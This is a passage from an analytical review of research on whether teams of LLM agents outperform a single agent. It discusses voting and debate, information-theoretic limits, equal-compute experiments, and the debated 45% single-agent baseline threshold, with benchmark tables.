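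With a correlation of 0.3 and *r* = 0.95, adding the same common shock to the five-step example cuts the team's gain from 114% to 61%. At ten steps, the gain falls from 360% to 160%. Deeper tasks still gain more, so at this correlation shared failures weaken Tang and colleagues' conclusion but don't reverse it. Above a correlation of about 0.77, however, the team does worse than the single agent, and its disadvantage grows with depth.

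A fair comparison would also let the single agent use the team's budget to think for longer. Some errors remain however many tokens the model uses, so longer thinking has an error floor too. In Theorem 6, Anchan and Sen compare *N* short attempts and a vote with one attempt with *N* times the budget. For large *N*, voting does better if its shared-failure floor is lower than the floor for longer thinking, and worse if it is higher.

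In their illustration, 16.1% of short attempts fail, and 8% of attempts would still fail with unlimited thinking. Under a common shock, the failure floors for voting and longer thinking are equal at a correlation of 0.08/0.161, or 0.497. The vote did better at every number of samples they plotted when the correlation was 0 or 0.2, and longer thinking did better when it was 0.5 or 0.8. They chose these numbers to show how the theorem works. Applying it to a real task would require measuring both floors.

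### Whether debate makes a better selector

Debate could still justify using several agents if reading each other's reasoning led them to the correct answer more often than a vote would. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, tested this by comparing debate with self-consistency, allowing each method at most 16 generated answers per problem. For self-consistency, they had one model answer 16 times and took the most common answer. For debate, they tried two agents for eight rounds, four agents for four rounds and eight agents for two rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, which covers a range of difficulty, and on the much harder AIME competition problems. The debate columns show the best of the three versions.

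| Model | MATH500, voting | MATH500, debate | AIME, voting | AIME, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1 | 72.0 | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 80.2 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1 | 82.3 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4 | 78.8 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 79.2 | 16.7 | 13.3 |

Debate led on AIME with the three smallest models, and its only other lead was 0.4 points on MATH500 with GPT-4o-mini. This gives Tang and colleagues some support, since hard problems favoured debate where the model was weak. But the leads on AIME are 2.2 points or less, which is little more than one problem in a set of 60, and taking the best of three versions inflates debate's scores. Hard competition problems also differ from easy ones in more than the length of their reasoning. Debate had no advantage on AIME with the larger models in the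 table, and even those are much weaker than current models.

Yang and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the pattern. On very hard problems, the sampled answers vary so much that the correct one may appear only once, so a vote is likely to miss it. When exactly one of four agents started with the right answer, the agents still settled on it after debating 64% of the time.

Other comparisons also find that debate repairs mistakes, but that voting does at least as well on the same budget. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a study of 23 small models, three agents debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics and 6.6 on a general knowledge test. Nine independent votes did as well or better. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gave both methods the same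 token limit, and debate did only slightly better on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) shows that when *n* agents debate and each reads a message of *m* tokens from every other agent, each has (*n* − 1)*m* fewer tokens left for its own reasoning. Debate can make up for this only if what the agents read raises the accuracy they are capable of. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate raised a small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of hard questions from 85% for a single agent to 90%, but it used 14.6 times as many tokens.

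*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why debate may add little. It models an agent's belief as a tally of support for each answer, and each answer the agent reads adds one to that answer's count. Suppose an agent's tally is six for the correct answer and four for a wrong one, a 60% belief in the correct answer. It then reads five answers from agents with the same belief. On average, three will be correct and two wrong, which makes the tally nine to six, still 60%. A particular debate can move the belief either way, but the belief's expected value doesn't change.

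The theorem assumes that each agent's belief in the correct answer equals the average belief among the agents it reads, and that a correct answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Choi and colleagues tested the effect of removing the second assumption by using the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a correct answer. After five rounds, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary debate and 77% for a vote. A real system has no answer key, so it needs another way to give correct answers more influence.

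In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues propose starting with more varied answers and having agents state their confidence. The evidence on variety is mixed. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams that mixed models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical models. But Yang and colleagues found that in mathematics, mixed teams usually did worse than their strongest member, which could already solve most of the problems the others could.

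Choi and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that Tang and colleagues used. On school mathematics, a single agent scored 75.7%, the best five-agent debate scored 94.0%, and a vote among five agents without debate scored 94.3%. Tang and colleagues compared debate only with a single answer, so much of the gain they measured could have come from collecting several answers.

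## The case that one agent does as well when compute is equal

Sceptics of multi-agent systems argue that extra computation explains most of the reported gains. A task may appear to suit a team only because the team read more, wrote more or tried more often. If so, the team's advantage should disappear when one agent gets the same compute budget and the same information. The sceptics support this argument with theorems about what information messages can carry and with experiments that give one agent and the team equal budgets.

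### Why messages cannot add information

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data cannot make them more informative about anything else. Suppose an agent finds that two companies have profit margins of 12.4% and 11.6%, and reports both as 12%. The next agent can no longer tell which company has the higher margin. The rounding does no harm if the question is only whether both margins exceed 10%, but no rewriting of the figures could give the next agent more information than the original figures would.

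Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply this to teams. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that a team's agents pass to one another. The agents write *M* from material in *C*, so *M* depends on *Y* only through *C*. The inequality then gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

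where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Let *P*(*X*) be the lowest error rate that any method of guessing *Y* from *X* could reach. An agent that holds *C* could copy any method a team uses to turn *M* into an answer. It would write the same messages, apply the same method, and be wrong exactly as often as the team. The best method based on *C* therefore does at least as well as the best method based on *M*, that is, *P*(*C*) ≤ *P*(*M*).

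This result assumes that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly. Real models overlook things, particularly in long or confusing texts. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing the context *C* with a degraded version. The inequality still ranks the full context above both the degraded context and the messages, but doesn't rank those two against each other, so a team that filters the material well could beat a single agent that reads it badly.

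The argument also leaves out the computation needed to reach an answer. The question "What are the prime factors of 8,051?" already determines its answer, so the message "83 and 97" adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it is still very useful to a reader who can't do the factoring. The proof doesn't include a token budget either. The theorem shows that a team cannot beat an ideal reasoner with the same material, but only experiments can show whether an actual model does better alone on a given budget.

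### Matching the thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela ran such experiments on multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts to answer (for example, where the director of a particular film was born). They used the FRAMES dataset and the 1,175 four-hop questions in MuSiQue. The prompts gave the models the question but no documents or search tools. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

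Each side had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. The single agent could use the whole allowance in one call, while the teams had to share it among their members. There were five kinds of team:

- In a sequential team, a planner splits the question into ordered steps and each worker passes its result to the next.
- In a parallel-subtask team, the planner looks for parts that workers can do independently.
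- In a parallel-role team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the whole question.
- In a debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- In an ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

The table gives the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the four models and two datasets.

| Token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
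|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.342 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.396 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

At 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, most teams scored higher than the single agent. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average. At 10,000 tokens, the three designs in which agents repeat or check the same work had almost caught up, while the two that divide the work were still about three to four points behind. This fits the view that splitting a chain of dependent facts among agents hurts performance.

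The comparison is less equal at the higher limits because models could stop before reaching them. With a limit of 10,000, Qwen3-30B used about 1,300 thinking tokens per FRAMES question alone, 4,100 in a debate and 5,600 in an ensemble. The teams therefore needed three to four times as many tokens to do as well as the single agent. At a limit of 1,000, the single agent used 800 and the debate 1,000, so the comparison was much closer to equal.

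The one clear exception to the overall pattern is Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate beat the ordinary single agent at every token limit, for example by 0.470 to 0.419 at 5,000 tokens. But Gemini's token limit is only a guide, and at that setting the single agent produced only about 280 words of visible reasoning. When Tran and Kiela told it to weigh several interpretations before answering, its score rose to 0.455, which closed most of the gap without a second agent.

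They also looked at the questions that only one side got right. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, there were 124 MuSiQue questions that only the single agent got right and 72 that only the sequential team did. On 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The same happened to the single agent on nine of the 72.

Some evidence from other kinds of task supports this result. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a single agent with a three-role team after an automatic search had tuned both. With the same total number of model calls, the team was 1.5 points ahead, well within the noise. In a separate comparison where the team used two to three times as much computation as the single agent, both scored 0.739.

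These results don't directly contradict those of Kim and colleagues, whose agent teams gained so much on financial analysis. *PACE* (2026), a paper on separating the effects of coordination, repeated sampling and longer thinking, points out that Kim and colleagues matched iterations on tasks that require tools, while Tran and Kiela matched thinking tokens on questions that need no tools.

### When the single agent's reasoning is damaged

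Tran and Kiela tested the exception to their theory by damaging the reasoning before the model answered. They compared the single agent with the sequential team, using Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue with a 1,000-token limit. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent did better. At 50% the two were closer, and at 70% the team was clearly better. Masking tokens with a blank symbol gave a similar but weaker reversal.

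Other kinds of damage did not put the team ahead. The single agent kept a small lead when the researchers deleted the largest share of words, and it stayed ahead throughout when they inserted irrelevant sentences. A team therefore seems to help more when a line of reasoning contains misleading material than when it is incomplete or padded.

The main text of the paper describes this as damage to the context, but the appendix shows that only the model's own thinking text was altered and the question stayed intact. This may have favoured the team, because each worker could write an undamaged result for the next one. As Anchan and Sen note, the experimenters chose the amount of damage, so the test does not show how far a model's accuracy falls as its context fills during a long task.

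### What counts as new information

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a more general version of the argument. They model a team as a network of decision makers. All may see a common signal, such as the user's request, and each may also receive a private signal from outside, such as a search result. The decision makers send one another messages, and the last one acts.

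Their Proposition 6 compares this network with a central decision maker that has all the outside signals and uses them as well as possible. The network's expected loss can never be lower than the central decision maker's, however the agents divide the work or talk to each other. As before, this is because the central decision maker could simulate the whole network.

The benefit of a team therefore depends on which of its parts bring in outside information. Database queries, web searches and observations of the environment do this, as do independent checks, such as running a program's tests, provided their results were not already predictable. A planner, a critic and a reviewer that share one model and read the same documents add no outside information, and an agent that only rereads its own draft cannot raise the limit on the team's performance. In the theoretical model, human review is a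 separate option for when the system's own risk of error is too high.

The need for new information is a reason to use tools but not necessarily a team, because the central decision maker also receives every tool result. A team gains only if it collects evidence that one agent would not have. This may partly explain the results on Kim and colleagues' financial questions, where one worker searched the news while another read company filings. Ao and colleagues argue that a fair test of an arrangement has to hold constant both this evidence and the amount of information that reaches the final decision.

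Their Theorem 8 measures how much is lost when one agent passes a message to another. Suppose that the evidence makes option A 90% likely in half of all cases and 60% likely in the other half, and that an agent reports only that A is more likely. The next agent's belief is then 75% in every case. If the next agent only has to choose an option, nothing is lost, because it chooses A either way. If it has to decide whether the answer needs checking, the difference between 90% and 60% matters. Under the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between stated probabilities and the outcome, the message increases the average loss by 0.045. Under a logarithmic score, the losses from successive messages in a chain add up, although a message that preserves the relevant beliefs causes no loss.

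Their experiments illustrate both halves of the theory. On 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.7% alone, 43.5% in a relay of three agents and 22.5% in a relay of five, below the 25% expected from guessing. An ordinary team would lose far less, because in these relays the first agent was told not to answer and the later agents never saw the question. On a subset of 50 questions, three-agent relays scored 75.2% when the agents passed on a probability for each option and 58.1% when they passed on prose.

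To test whether new information helps, the researchers gave a single agent access to Wikipedia, but this did not improve its accuracy on the same 200 questions (87.2%). On questions about fictional entities that the model could not know, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. Both tests used one agent, so the improvement came entirely from the information.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, find a related limit on voting and debate. Neither can be more informative than the agents' private information pooled together. A team could still beat each of its members when they know different things. The researchers got better results on six question-answering benchmarks by combining the agents' estimated probabilities than by voting or debate.

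### An audit of automatically designed teams

Matched budgets matter most when testing systems meant to find a good team by themselves. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six frameworks that automatically choose the agents' roles or how they work together, against a baseline of self-consistency with five answers per question. They used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on science questions, advanced mathematics, software repairs and BrowseComp-Plus.

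They also built a task that should suit a team. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. The task is to find which investor could have reached a given profit first, or last. For each investor, an agent has to find the trades, calculate the profit so far, work out the price still needed and search for dates with that price. Each investor's steps form a chain that is independent of the others until the final comparison, so the graph has the same general shape as in the earlier four-company example.

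The table gives GPT-5's accuracy and the total cost on three of the tasks.

| System | BrowseComp-Plus | Advanced mathematics | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 83.9% ($67) | 33.9% ($116) | 57.0% ($478) |
| DyLAN | 76.2% ($46) | 35.5% ($115) | 61.3% ($1,190) |
| MAS-Zero | 71.6% ($1,370) | 38.2% ($1,288) | 33.8% ($9,239) |
| AFlow | 75.8% ($190) | 32.7% ($785) | 56.9% ($901) |
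| MaAS | 81.6% ($126) | 35.3% ($221) | 54.5% ($795) |
| ADAS | 67.6% ($650) | 34.6% ($847) | 20.2% ($427) |
| MAS-Orchestra | 77.9% ($87) | 37.6% ($147) | 63.0% ($910) |
| Expert-designed team | not tested | not tested | 96.5% ($555) |

Self-consistency beat every framework on BrowseComp-Plus with all four models, and in most other comparisons. The main exceptions were in advanced mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini, though some frameworks also led on the science questions with Gemini and GPT-OSS. Small leads for self-consistency should be treated with some caution because Jwalapuram and colleagues report the best baseline score they observed across the frameworks' set-ups. Self-consistency often cost less than a tenth as much as the most expensive frameworks, although some of the frameworks' costs include a one-off search for a good design.

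This half of the audit gives little evidence about whether dividing a task helps, because most of the frameworks mostly repeated work, at extra expense, and hardly divided it. Half of the 14 designs that AFlow produced ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. In DyLAN, the agents agreed immediately and unanimously in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. Giving them expert roles did not help. On the science questions, a team of general assistants scored 54.4%, while a team with the roles of physicist, chemist, biologist and assistant scored 53.4%.

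The expert-designed team did divide the task. One agent turned the problem into a structured list of investors and targets. For each investor, a second agent extracted the relevant prices and trades, and a third did the calculations. An ordinary Python program ran these two steps for the investors in parallel and made the final comparison. The team raised GPT-5's accuracy from 57.0% to 96.5% and cost about 16% more money than self-consistency.

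Small improvements on each chain can produce a jump of this size. The problems have about four investors on average. If each investor's chain succeeds independently and one mistake makes the answer wrong, 57% overall corresponds to about 87% per investor, and 96.5% to about 99%. It is less clear that context length explains the jump. An appendix describes the price data as more than 50,000 tokens long, but the dataset's statistics put the average prompt at about 4,300, which is short for GPT-5.

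The same division raised GPT-OSS from 26.1% to 36.1% but GPT-4o only from 22.1% to 22.6%. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's result to persistent mistakes in calculation and retrieval. The task was equally decomposable for all three models, so decomposability alone cannot predict the gain, which also depends on whether the model can do the parts.

The comparison also doesn't show what caused GPT-5's gain. The expert-designed team had a plan written by people who knew the task, as well as a program to coordinate the work and compare the results. The self-consistency baseline had neither. The researchers did not test how one agent would do with the same plan and program.

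### One agent playing every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports this kind of test for other workflows. Many teams are homogeneous, meaning all the agents run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and tools. A single agent can imitate such a team in one long conversation. At each turn it receives the next role's instructions, does that role's job and keeps the result in its context.

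According to the paper's Proposition 1, the imitation is exact if the tools give the same result for the same input, the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history, and both versions use the same random choices when generating text. The same model then receives the same text at every step and produces the same output. In practice, the contexts can differ, because a separate agent may see only part of the history that the single agent accumulates.

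The table compares the two versions of workflows designed by AFlow, all running on GPT-4o mini. HumanEval and MBPP test programming, GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and HotpotQA and DROP test question answering.

| Benchmark | Separate agents | One agent | Cost, separate | Cost, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1 | 91.1 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| MBPP | 78.8 | 78.8 | $0.39 | $0.28 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 92.9 | $1.13 | $0.70 |
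| MATH | 55.6 | 53.8 | $2.34 | $2.04 |
| HotpotQA | 72.1 | 68.4 | $1.44 | $0.53 |
| DROP | 83.1 | 81.1 | $0.77 | $0.35 |

One agent came close on most tests, but it scored 3.7 points lower than the separate agents on HotpotQA and about two points lower on MATH and DROP. The paper's own method, OneFlow, designs workflows and favours fewer roles with fuller instructions. On OneFlow's workflows, one agent equalled or slightly beat the separate agents on all six tests. It also matched them on TravelPlanner, a planning benchmark that requires tools.

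The savings come from the KV cache, which stores a model's calculations for text it has already processed so they don't have to be repeated. The dollar figures for one agent are estimates that assume ideal caching. When the researchers measured running time with the small open model Qwen3-8B, an AFlow workflow took 53.5 seconds per HumanEval problem with one agent and 55.0 seconds with separate calls. Accuracy rose from 86.8% to 90.5%.

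Planning the work in stages can still help, even when one agent carries out every stage. On MBPP, the AFlow workflow scored 78.8 with either one agent or several, compared with 73.3 for a simple instruction to think step by step.

The argument is weaker for teams that mix models, because one model cannot reproduce another's knowledge or share its cache. In a small trial, however, workflows that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly did no better than the best workflow that used only one of them. On DROP, for instance, the mixed team scored 85.5 and the best Claude-only team scored 87.5. An automatic search designed the mixed teams, so a better combination may exist.

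### Which task attributes survive

With equal compute, depth is a much weaker reason to use a team. The gains that Tang and colleagues derived for long chains came from making several attempts at each step, which one agent can also do. Dividing a chain among agents adds handoffs, which can only preserve or lose information. Depth could still favour a team if a single agent's accuracy falls enough as its context fills, a case the theorems exclude by assumption.

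The warning about sequential dependency is better supported, because the sequential teams' results on multi-hop questions fit the view that messages lose some of the history. But the loss depends on the message format as well as the order of the steps, and a good format can reduce it.

Parallel width is still a good reason to use a team when time is short, because a single agent has to play every role in turn. The equal-budget comparisons don't capture this advantage, since they count tokens, calls or money rather than hours. The case for higher accuracy is narrower, because the parallel workers must gather evidence that one agent would miss or avoid getting confused where one agent would.

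Decomposability is still a reason to plan the work carefully, provided the model can do the resulting parts. The share-price task shows how much dividing the work well can help, but not that several agents have to carry it out. Capability breadth still favours several agents only when they differ in substance. For example, access to different databases, or models with different knowledge, can add information that a new job title in the prompt cannot.

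## The case that the single agent's own score is the better predictor

Another view is that a team helps when one agent does badly alone and stops helping once one agent does well, whether the work is parallel or sequential. The measure used is the single-agent baseline, the share of a set of tasks that one agent solves by itself. The main support for this view comes from the same experiment as the case for task structure, because Kim and colleagues later changed which of their findings they put first.

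There are simple reasons to expect such a pattern. Where one agent already scores 90%, a team can gain at most 10 points but has 90 to lose. Discussion can also do harm as well as good, since it can correct an agent that is wrong and mislead one that is right. *PACE* includes a model of this. In each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents start out right, the expected change in that share is

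(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*,

which is positive when *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*) and negative above it. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 50% gain ten points in a round, while agents that start at 90% lose six. A threshold of 45% would mean that agents are slightly easier to talk out of a right answer than into one. The model unrealistically assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same however many of the other agents are right. Still, it shows why a threshold might exist, and why it would probably differ between models and tasks.

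### How the main finding changed

The first version of the Kim study covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks. Its equation for predicting scores explained about 52% of the variation in held-out scores (cross-validated R² of about 0.52). The abstract listed three main effects: coordination overhead on tasks that need many tools, falling returns from adding agents once the single agent's score passes about 45%, and error amplification. In the January 2026 summary, Kim and colleagues put the contrast between parallel and sequential tasks first, and concluded that "smarter models don't replace the need for multi-agent systems, they accelerate it".

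The journal version almost reverses the emphasis, and Kim and colleagues lead with the baseline in its title and abstract. By then the study had grown to 260 configurations on six benchmarks, and the R² had fallen to 0.373. It rose to 0.413 when they replaced their index of general ability with each model's average single-agent score across all six. This suggests that a model's record on agent tasks is a better predictor than its results on general tests, although the average includes the benchmark whose scores the equation is predicting.

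### The equation and the 45% threshold

The equation predicts a configuration's score, not the team's gain over a single agent. Its inputs are the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single-agent baseline, and measures of coordination such as overhead and redundancy. It also has nine interaction terms, which let the effect of one input depend on another.

None of the inputs measures sequential dependency or decomposability, even though the January summary says the model uses decomposability. The domain complexity score belongs to a separate analysis. The equation therefore can't show that the baseline matters more than structure. If structure affects the scores, some of its effect will show up in other inputs that differ between benchmarks, including the baseline.

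The threshold comes from two terms. In the six-benchmark version, the number of agents has a coefficient of 0.040, and its interaction with the baseline has a coefficient of −0.236. If *B* is the baseline, measured in standard deviations above the average, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*B*.

This is zero when *B* = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17 standard deviations, which Kim and colleagues convert to a baseline of about 45%. The coefficients in the first version were 0.063 and −0.408, which gave 0.15 standard deviations and also a baseline of about 45%.

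The threshold is less certain than its stability suggests, because the confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate includes zero. The data therefore do not show whether adding agents helps or hurts at an average baseline. If the true value were zero, the threshold would equal the average baseline in the sample. The single-agent scores on the six benchmarks average 45.5%, which is very close to the published threshold.

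The derivation also changes the number of agents while keeping everything else constant. In practice, replacing one agent with a team raises the coordination overhead, which has its own terms in the equation. The full equation therefore doesn't predict a tie between a team and a single agent at a baseline of 45%.

### Which results survive stricter tests

Configurations on the same benchmark share its tasks, tools and grading, so the 260 configurations are not independent evidence. Cluster-robust errors allow for this by treating the data as six groups of related results. Separately, the Holm–Bonferroni correction sets a stricter threshold for significance because the researchers tested 19 coefficients at once. The table gives the p-values for the three terms that involve the baseline; values below 0.05 are conventionally significant.

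| Term | Ordinary | Cluster-robust | Holm–Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Baseline × error amplification | 0.022 | 0.030 | above 0.10 |
| Baseline × number of agents | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.084 |

Only the baseline passes both checks. Its coefficient is positive (0.250), which mainly shows that configurations score higher on tasks where a single agent also scores higher. Kim and colleagues take this as confirmation that the benefits of coordination run out as the baseline rises, but the coefficient would also be positive if every team beat its single agent by exactly five points at every baseline. The threshold comes from the baseline's interaction with the number of agents, which fails both checks.

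The interaction with error amplification is more relevant, since it implies that arrangements that amplify errors more also lose more when the baseline is high. It is significant under the cluster-robust test but not after correction for multiple tests, and it relies on the trace-level factors, which have only one value per arrangement.

In the first preprint, adding the baseline to a simpler version of the equation that already included the model, the tools and the arrangement raised the R² on held-back scores from 0.430 to 0.431. A later step raised it to 0.513, but that step added the coordination measures and the interactions together, so it does not show how much the baseline contributed.

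### Testing the threshold on 16 pairs

Kim and colleagues also tested the 45% rule with eight models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark. The first preprint had derived the threshold from the other four benchmarks, so these two tested it on new data.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved alone and the average for the four kinds of team. It also includes Gemini 3 Flash, which is not one of the 16.

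| Model | SWE-bench, alone | SWE-bench, teams | Terminal-Bench, alone | Terminal-Bench, teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 5 | 31.3 | 25 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15 | 30.0 | 15 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40 | 43.8 | 30 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 38.8 | 20 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | 65 | 60.0 | 30 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 52.5 | 45 | 23.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70 | 45.0 | 25 | 30.0 |
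| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 66.3 | 60 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 72.5 | 60 | 50.0 |

The SWE-bench columns are the study's best evidence that the single-agent baseline matters. Every model attempted the same 20 tasks, so task structure cannot explain why using a team helped the three weakest models and hurt the six strongest.

The evidence from Terminal-Bench is less convincing, because only three of the six models that scored below 45% alone did better on average across the four teams. Kim and colleagues report a higher match rate because they counted a pair as a gain if the best of the four teams beat the single agent. If the four teams' average is used instead, the rule is right for 13 of the 16 pairs. Choosing the best of four noisy scores makes a gain more likely, and three of the six gains on Terminal-Bench amount to one extra task out of 20.

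There is also a statistical reason why gains tend to shrink as baselines rise. If a single agent has a lucky run, its baseline goes up and the team's apparent gain goes down by the same amount. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, derive the size of this effect. Let *β* be the true change in the gain for each point of baseline, and let *λ* be the share of the variation in measured baselines that is real rather than chance. With enough data, the measured slope approaches

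*λβ* − (1 − *λ*).

If a fifth of the variation in baseline scores is chance, a study would find a slope of −0.2 even if the true gain did not depend on the baseline.

On SWE-bench, the average team's gain falls by 0.52 points for each extra point in the single agent's baseline score. With 20 tasks per score, chance could account for at most about 0.14 of that, so most of the decline looks real. On Terminal-Bench, the gain falls by 0.44 points, but chance could account for up to 0.41 of that because the models' baselines are closer together.

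Yang and Shi also simulated tests the size of the original. When the true gain fell by 0.3 points per point of baseline, the rule matched 74% of pairs on average and reached 15 out of 16 (94%) in only 4% of simulations. With no real relationship between baseline and gain, it still matched 60% on average. A score of 94% is therefore partly luck, and should be compared with 60% rather than 50%.

### Baseline against structure on the six benchmarks

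The two benchmarks with the clearest results don't show which explanation is better, because both explanations predict both results correctly. Finance-Agent is parallel and has a low baseline, while PlanCraft is sequential and has a baseline above the threshold. The table adds the other four benchmarks, with structural predictions taken from Kim and colleagues' descriptions of the tasks. The last column gives the range of the four teams' results in percentage points.

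| Benchmark | Baseline | 45% rule | Structure | Team results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 34.9% | Gain | Gain | +20 to +28 |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | Loss | Loss | −40 to −22 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | Loss | Gain | −8 to −1 |
| Workbench | 62.9% | Loss | Gain | −7 to +4 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | Gain | Unclear | −11 to +3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | Gain | Unclear | −7 to +1 |

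The rules give different predictions for SWE-bench and Workbench, and the baseline rule predicts somewhat better on both. All four teams scored below the single agent on SWE-bench, and three of the four scored slightly below it on Workbench. On Terminal-Bench, the baseline rule predicts a gain, but three of the four teams scored below the single agent.

The baseline does much worse at predicting the size of the effect. Finance-Agent, Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp-Plus have baselines within about three points of each other, yet the best team gained 28 points on Finance-Agent and no more than three on either of the others. Workbench has a higher baseline than PlanCraft, so its teams should have lost more, but they lost far less. Something other than the baseline must explain these differences, and plausible candidates are decomposability, the number of tools and the way each benchmark grades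 its answers.

A parallel task that one agent does well and a sequential task that one agent does badly would separate the explanations better, but both combinations are missing. OpenAI's models on Finance-Agent come close to the first. Kim and colleagues report that these models scored 46.5% alone and 79% in centralised teams, a large gain from just above the threshold. But elsewhere in the preprint they give the same models' single-agent score as 39%, so this case doesn't settle which explanation is right.

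A baseline also doesn't distinguish chance failures, which repeated attempts can fix, from tasks that the model always fails.

### Newer models

*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems? Why Not Both?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage of teams shrinks as the underlying models improve. The study reported what each system cost but did not give the systems equal compute. Kim and colleagues cite it as evidence that a leading model on its own often beats a team.

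Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 solved 45% alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. All three have the same score on the researchers' index of general ability, and their best teams finished within two points of each other, so the gain depended almost entirely on how well the model did alone. This supports the baseline rule, although this is only three models and each gain is again calculated from the best of four teams.

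The most direct replication goes against the rule. Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance and tested six models on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated airline, shop or telecoms customer. The agent has to follow a written policy and make the right changes to a database or a device. They compared a single agent with a team of three: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database, and a policy adviser. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the 75th percentile of the single agent's output per conversation.

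Thirteen combinations of model and domain passed the researchers' checks that the team was running correctly. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. The rule favours a single agent when its own score is above 45% and a team when it is below. It predicted the right direction in ten of the 12 combinations where the score was clearly on one side of 45%, and all ten were above it. The team also did worse in the two below it, so a rule that always favoured a single agent would have been right about all 12.

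The 45% rule makes a distinctive prediction only for the two combinations below the threshold. On telecoms tasks, GPT-5 nano scored 32.7% alone and 19.3% in a team, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 34.0% alone and 12.0% in a team. Without the token limit, Flash-Lite's team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, while GPT-5 nano's team still scored ten points lower than its single agent.

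The tie came from GPT-5 nano on airline tasks, where it scored 42.7% alone. With a different model playing the customer, it scored 37.3% alone and the team gained ten points. This is the only clear gain in the study, and it fits the rule. But Yang and Shi made many comparisons, and the difference between the two simulated customers could be due to chance.

To avoid the statistical problem described above, Yang and Shi also compared each gain with the model's single-agent score in the other two domains. The slope was −0.41, with a confidence interval from −1.51 to +0.68. This interval includes a steep decline, no relationship and a moderate rise, so the study does not rule out the baseline effect.

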